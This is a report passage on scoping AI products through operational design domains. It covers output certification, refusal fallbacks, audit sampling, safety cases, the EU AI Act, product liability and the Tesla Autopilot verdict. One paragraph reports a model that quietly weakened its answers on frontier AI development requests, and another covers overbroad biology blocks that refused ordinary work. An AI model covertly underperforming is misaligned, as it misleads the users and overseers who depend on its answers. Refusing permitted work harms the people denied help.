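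Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In the medical test, the main model, Llama-3-8B, had 8 billion parameters and the guide had 184 million. They trained the guide on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a biomedical collection, and then on the main model's answers to PubMedQA questions. They used non-medical questions and answers from a general collection to represent everything outside the domain.

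They first chose *k* so that the system refused 10 per cent of good answers. The bound was then below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95 per cent of the outside samples in all three tests. The setting that best separated medical answers from others rejected 99 per cent of outside answers and only 1 per cent of medical ones, but its guarantees were weaker. To certify every outside sample at 10⁻⁵ with a single try, the system had to refuse about 15 per cent of good answers.

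Certification also lowered the system's score on PubMedQA, where an answer counted only if it was correct and the system would have released it. The unrestricted model scored 73.4 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent with certification at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7 per cent at 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues suggest a level of about 10⁻⁹, much nearer the stricter of these two, for a company that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one out-of-domain answer a year. Allowing the system more tries recovers many of the refused answers and loosens the bound only slightly.

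Even that suggestion overstates the guarantee, because the bound applies to each answer separately. If a million wordings of the same bad advice each had a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bound on giving that advice in any of those wordings would be one in 10,000. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the bounds over all of *F*, so they take the worst case in their sample. An answer outside that sample could have a weaker bound.

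Because the guide doesn't see the prompt, it can also approve an answer that doesn't fit the question. In the paper's example of a tax chatbot, "Once a year" is a fine reply to a question about tax reports, but the system might also release it to someone who asks how often to shower. A small guide often can't tell a true statement from its opposite, so the method can keep a medical chatbot on the topic of medicine without making its answers correct. The method also needs the main model's token probabilities, which a company renting a model may not be able to get.

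### Choosing a fallback

When a request fails a check, the assistant can refuse, ask what the customer meant, explain how to get access, hand over to staff or pass the request to a less capable model. Wybitul would base the response on the classifier's confidence. If the system is fairly sure that an answer is restricted, it refuses and names the credential the user needs. In a borderline case, it can let the model write the answer, then log and review it before the user sees it.

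The fallback determines how much harm a mistaken refusal does. In the 2 per cent case above, a flat refusal leaves 980 customers a day without an answer to a valid question. Staff could answer them if every refusal were passed on, but 2,880 conversations at five minutes each would take 240 hours, a full working day for 30 people. The supplier might therefore refuse obvious homework at once and keep its staff for requests that look like billing problems. If the assistant has already begun to change an account, it also has to finish or undo the change, much as a self-driving car shouldn't stop halfway through a junction.

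Users should also know when a fallback has happened. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a backlash against Anthropic within hours of the release of Claude Fable 5. The model's 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures, revealed that Fable would quietly weaken its answers when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development. A user who doesn't know that an answer was deliberately weakened may rely on it, and can't complain if the filter made a mistake. A company might still prefer silence, because a notice shows people where the limit is.

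### Recording domain exits and revising the limits

For each domain exit, the supplier should record the request, the check that caught it, the fallback and what happened next. Mistaken refusals will be much easier to find in this record than missed exits. In the 2 per cent case, a reviewer who reads 100 refusals will find about 34 that should have gone through. The filter also accepted 97,120 requests, of which 100 were outside the domain, so a reviewer would have to read nearly a thousand accepted requests to find one that should have been refused. Unless the supplier also has accepted requests reviewed, almost all its evidence will favour looser limits.

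Anthropic loosened limits of this kind in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests the original limits blocked a lot of ordinary biology. However, the figure does not measure how many dangerous requests get through under the new rules.

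Keeping records reduces people's privacy. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic retains users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, with exceptions for some customers. An electricity supplier's logs would contain people's debts and addresses, so the supplier would need to decide how long to keep the logs and who may read them.

The supplier also has to work out whether a wrong refusal came from the filter or from the ODD. If customers can't get help with a bill that the ODD plainly covers, engineers should fix the filter. If hundreds of people ask about moving house, which the ODD doesn't cover, the supplier must decide whether to add a new slice. Some revisions will be necessary even if the permitted uses stay the same. For instance, a guide model trained on old bills may give low probabilities to correct answers about a new tariff, and the assistant will refuse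 to explain the tariff until engineers retrain the guide.

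## Using stated limits in standards, regulation and liability

So far, only the company has checked whether its product stays within its operational design domain (ODD). Krawczuk also wants outsiders to check, and wants the company to be liable when its limits fail. The camp project planned a small step in this direction, which was to draft a specification and publish it as a request for comments. Krawczuk made a fuller case in October 2025, about eighteen months after the camp, in Haimes and Krawczuk's podcast episode *AI Safety for Who?*

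Krawczuk argued there that the rules for self-driving cars are a decent example of how to regulate AI. As Krawczuk described them, a company has to apply for a permit to put a self-driving car on the road, even if it calls this a research project. It also has to submit a safety concept built around an ODD, which covers what the company will test and in which conditions, why it thinks the car is safe and what evidence it has. If something goes wrong, the company is liable unless it can show that it couldn't reasonably have expected the problem. Krawczuk wants the same template for AI products, with "clear liability and also clear purposes", and would put the burden on the provider. An earlier episode, muckrAIkers' *The Co-opting of Safety*, links to Khlaaf's paper on ODDs for AI, so Krawczuk probably knew of the paper by then.

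Krawczuk also described what amounts to a fallback for when a user mentions suicide. He said the chatbot should show a large notice that AI is not appropriate for this, give a helpline and not engage further. Haimes added that the wording matters a lot and that the message should help the person reach care, because anyone can open a new chat and try again.

Krawczuk argued that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, follows the process and hasn't killed anybody, while Tesla avoids official self-driving tests in California because it would have to report its failures. Haimes doubted the claim about Waymo and objected that the rules work only for companies acting in good faith, since Tesla sells a feature called "Full Self-Driving" anyway. Rules based on operational design domains therefore also have to work against companies that try to get around them.

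### Audits, safety cases and standards

In their 2021 *Science* article, Avin, Krawczuk and colleagues gave more detail on checking companies' claims. They recommended that auditors see information a company can't publish, such as users' data, and then either confirm the company's claims or release anonymised findings. They also wanted failed audits to have meaningful consequences and auditors to have strong incentives to report accurately.

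A written ODD gives an auditor specific claims to test. If the electricity supplier promises that its assistant never moves a payment by more than 14 days, the auditor can inspect the billing software, try to get a 15-day change and search the records for one.

Claims about text need sampling. Suppose the supplier claims that its assistant answers at most one in 1,000 of the requests that fall outside its ODD. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is

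(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the auditor needs about 3/*p* tests without a single failure. That means about 3,000 tests for a rate of one in 1,000, and 300,000 for one in 100,000. The tests also have to include deliberate attempts to get past the filter.

A product can pass all these tests and still be dangerous, because the limits may be wrong. To show that the limits are safe, a company can write a safety case, which explains step by step, with evidence, why the system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), industries such as energy and petrochemicals used to rely on design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics complained that following the rules didn't encourage companies to assess safety comprehensively. In a safety case, the company has to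 make the whole argument, and the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise.

A safety case has objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope, meaning the conditions in which the arguments hold. An ODD can supply much of the scope. The objective for the supplier's refunds might be that wrong payments are no more common than when staff handle the claims. The supplier could argue that the billing system blocks any refund that has no matching error, and offer test results as evidence. If the supplier later raises the £50 limit or changes the model, it has to check whether the argument still holds.

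Comparing the assistant with staff is a sensible choice. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, quotes Australia's Productivity Commission, which argues that regulators should compare an AI system with what would happen without it. A self-driving car, for example, should have to match a competent human driver rather than eliminate road deaths.

Buhl and colleagues think the scope can be broad, and they expect many advanced systems to be open to large numbers of users for almost any purpose. In their sketch of a safety case, the risk is unacceptable if a system has a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer then argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. This argument doesn't require a list of permitted uses, but it fails once a model is capable enough. The developer then has to show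 that the safeguards are adequate. An ODD becomes more useful at that point because safeguards are easier to test in a product with only a few permitted actions.

There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics quoted by Buhl and colleagues worry that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very difficult to write or review. An ODD leaves the reviewer less to check, but a developer can still argue confidently and wrongly that a billing assistant is safe.

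Auditing would also be easier if companies wrote their ODDs in a common form. Yoo argues that nobody can validate a system without a standard to measure it against, and expects different industries to need different standards. A driving standard from IEEE, an engineers' association, for example, covers seven common scenarios. It lists 23 attributes that an assessor can verify by inspection and six that only real-world validation can demonstrate. A standard for billing assistants could make a similar division. An assessor could inspect the identity check, but would need real traffic to measure how often the assistant turns away valid questions.

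Work on an American standard for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems, was at an early stage in June 2026. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), an announcement from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to contribute to project INCITS 594202x, but didn't include a draft. INCITS is a standards developer that ANSI accredits. The project concerns threats to public safety, such as AI that helps create cyber or biological weapons, so even the finished framework may be of little use to a company writing an ODD for a help desk.

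### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already has a concept close to an ODD. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider has in mind, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, technical documents, advertising and sales statements all help to establish this purpose, so a company that advertises a chatbot as a therapist will struggle to argue that therapy was never the chatbot's purpose.

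The Act covers both a system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside that purpose resulting from behaviour the provider could reasonably expect. In ODD terms, the provider of a high-risk system has to plan for uses outside the ODD that it can reasonably foresee. If the supplier's assistant were high-risk, the supplier couldn't ignore a customer's question about chest pain merely because the assistant's ODD covers only bills.

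Intended purpose matters because the Act mostly classifies systems by use. An assistant that explains bills is probably not high-risk, but it probably would be if the supplier added a slice in which it judged customers' creditworthiness. A company that changes the purpose of someone else's system to a high-risk one can also take on the duties of a provider.

General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, because the developer of a model that can write poems and rank job applicants doesn't have one use in mind. The Act therefore gives these developers separate duties, such as supplying documentation to companies that build on their models and, under Article 55, evaluating models that pose systemic risk. These duties apply regardless of how any one customer uses the model. A company that builds a product on the model can still state the product's purpose, and an ODD would make that statement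 much more exact.

*Musings from a lawyer turned AI safety researcher* describes a conference panel at which the two camps seemed to be having separate discussions. One side held that existing regulation still doesn't address the most dangerous risks, while the other held that the answer is to know the use case and classify it correctly. An ODD helps with classification but offers little protection against dangers that come from the model itself, such as criminals stealing the model and ignoring the ODD.

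The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and the duties of general-purpose model developers since August 2025. Those developers also have a code of practice, which the speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* describes as a kind of standard that helps companies comply, though technically it isn't one. Most of the high-risk duties, for which intended purpose matters most, were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus, so they may not yet apply as of December 2026.

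### Product liability

Product liability law settles who pays after someone gets hurt, whereas regulators can act beforehand. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

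A court deciding whether a product was defective considers how the company presented it and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. The directive's explanatory text includes in expected use any misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration. A published ODD is part of how a company presents its product, but it won't necessarily protect the company if users predictably use the product outside it.

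The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. Someone harmed by following an assistant's dangerous medical advice might have a claim, while a customer who loses money because the assistant wrongly refuses a refund would have to rely on another law.

Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, proposed in July 2026, would have US states apply product liability to advanced AI models. It is a model bill, which has no force unless a legislature enacts it. The bill would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer. An injured person could recover the full damages from the developer, a distributor or the company that deployed the model, provided that company's conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The companies would then divide the cost among themselves.

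The bill exempts a model "designed and deployed exclusively for a single, well-defined task" in a constrained environment. The products in Krawczuk's project would rarely qualify, even with a narrow ODD, because the bill assesses the underlying model's range by what it can do, whatever a particular product allows. The supplier's assistant may handle only billing, but its model can also write code and discuss medicine. Prompts and ordinary configuration also don't shift responsibility away from the developer.

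An ODD would matter more when a court decides whether the model was defective. For a model that operates autonomously in a bounded domain, the court would consider whether the designers specified the boundaries, whether people could monitor, change or stop the model, and whether the developer documented its "intended operational envelope" in a form that other companies could use. A control that is impractical in real conditions wouldn't be enough to defeat a claim.

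Developers would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer couldn't produce them, the court could infer that they would have counted against the developer. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that secrecy at AI labs makes it hard to verify safety claims or establish liability. These rules would help with that problem.

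### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida case shows what can happen when a maker states limits and leaves drivers to observe them. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone while the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

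The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways, which have no intersections, but let drivers use it elsewhere. By their account, Tesla had an ODD but didn't enforce it. They also argued that the name "Autopilot" was misleading (Fortune, 2025). Tesla argued that the technology had nothing to do with the crash and that McGee had overridden it by pressing the accelerator.

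In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case*. The jury assigned the rest of the responsibility to McGee, who had admitted being wrong to look for the phone and had settled separately. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* divides the award against Tesla into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

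Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The Chamber also objects to any duty to adopt car features that aren't standard in the industry. This objection matters more for ODDs than the argument about punitive damages because, if the court accepts it, a maker might be able to defend unenforced limits by pointing out that its competitors don't enforce theirs either.

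The case suggests that a maker can't count on stated limits to shift all the blame to the user. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the verdict doesn't show which argument persuaded the jury. Jurors may have cared more about the product's name, or about how well Tesla kept drivers attentive, than about the type of road. A chatbot's limits are also harder to enforce than a car's.

### Narrow limits as an excuse

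A company could set its limits so narrowly that most of the harm happens outside them, and then blame its users. In the October 2025 episode by Haimes and Krawczuk, Haimes similarly complains that AI companies promote chatbots for "wellness", such as help with stress and habits, while their terms exclude therapy. People often discuss wellness because they have a mental health problem, so under these terms they have to diagnose themselves.

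Warnings also work badly at scale. If users make a careless mistake once in 10,000 uses, a product with a million uses a day will have 100 such mistakes a day, even if the manual clearly forbids them. johnswentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, argues that the maker should usually be liable for misuse, since only a better design can prevent it across all users. The post is a response to a commenter who thought this ignored people's responsibility for how they use what they buy.

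A reply to *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* distinguishes users' mistakes from malice, which seems right. One design change can save every user from having to be careful all the time. Malice is much harder to design against, because a malicious user can adapt to the change. On this view, an electricity supplier should pay if its assistant lets a confused customer change the wrong account, but a criminal who forges identity documents should bear most of the blame for the resulting harm.

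The law can make stated limits less useful as an excuse by requiring companies to enforce them. It can also take a product's purpose from its advertising, as the AI Act does, so that a company can't advertise one product and describe another in its terms. The Future of Life Institute's bill would void user agreements that waive or limit claims under the bill. With rules like these, a narrow operational design domain protects a company mainly when the product stays within it.

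Companies still have an incentive to avoid writing detailed ODDs, because these can be used as evidence against them. If a supplier promises a 14-day limit and its assistant moves a payment by 20 days, it has clearly broken its promise. A competitor that promises only "a helpful assistant" hasn't broken any promise that specific, and its lawyers may well advise it to stay vague. The permits that Krawczuk described avoid this problem because a company that won't state its conditions doesn't get a permit. A similar rule for chatbots would have to treat a missing ODD at least as harshly as a broken one. Haimes would start with chatbots that people use for mental health support, and hold them to the standards that already apply to other mental health software.
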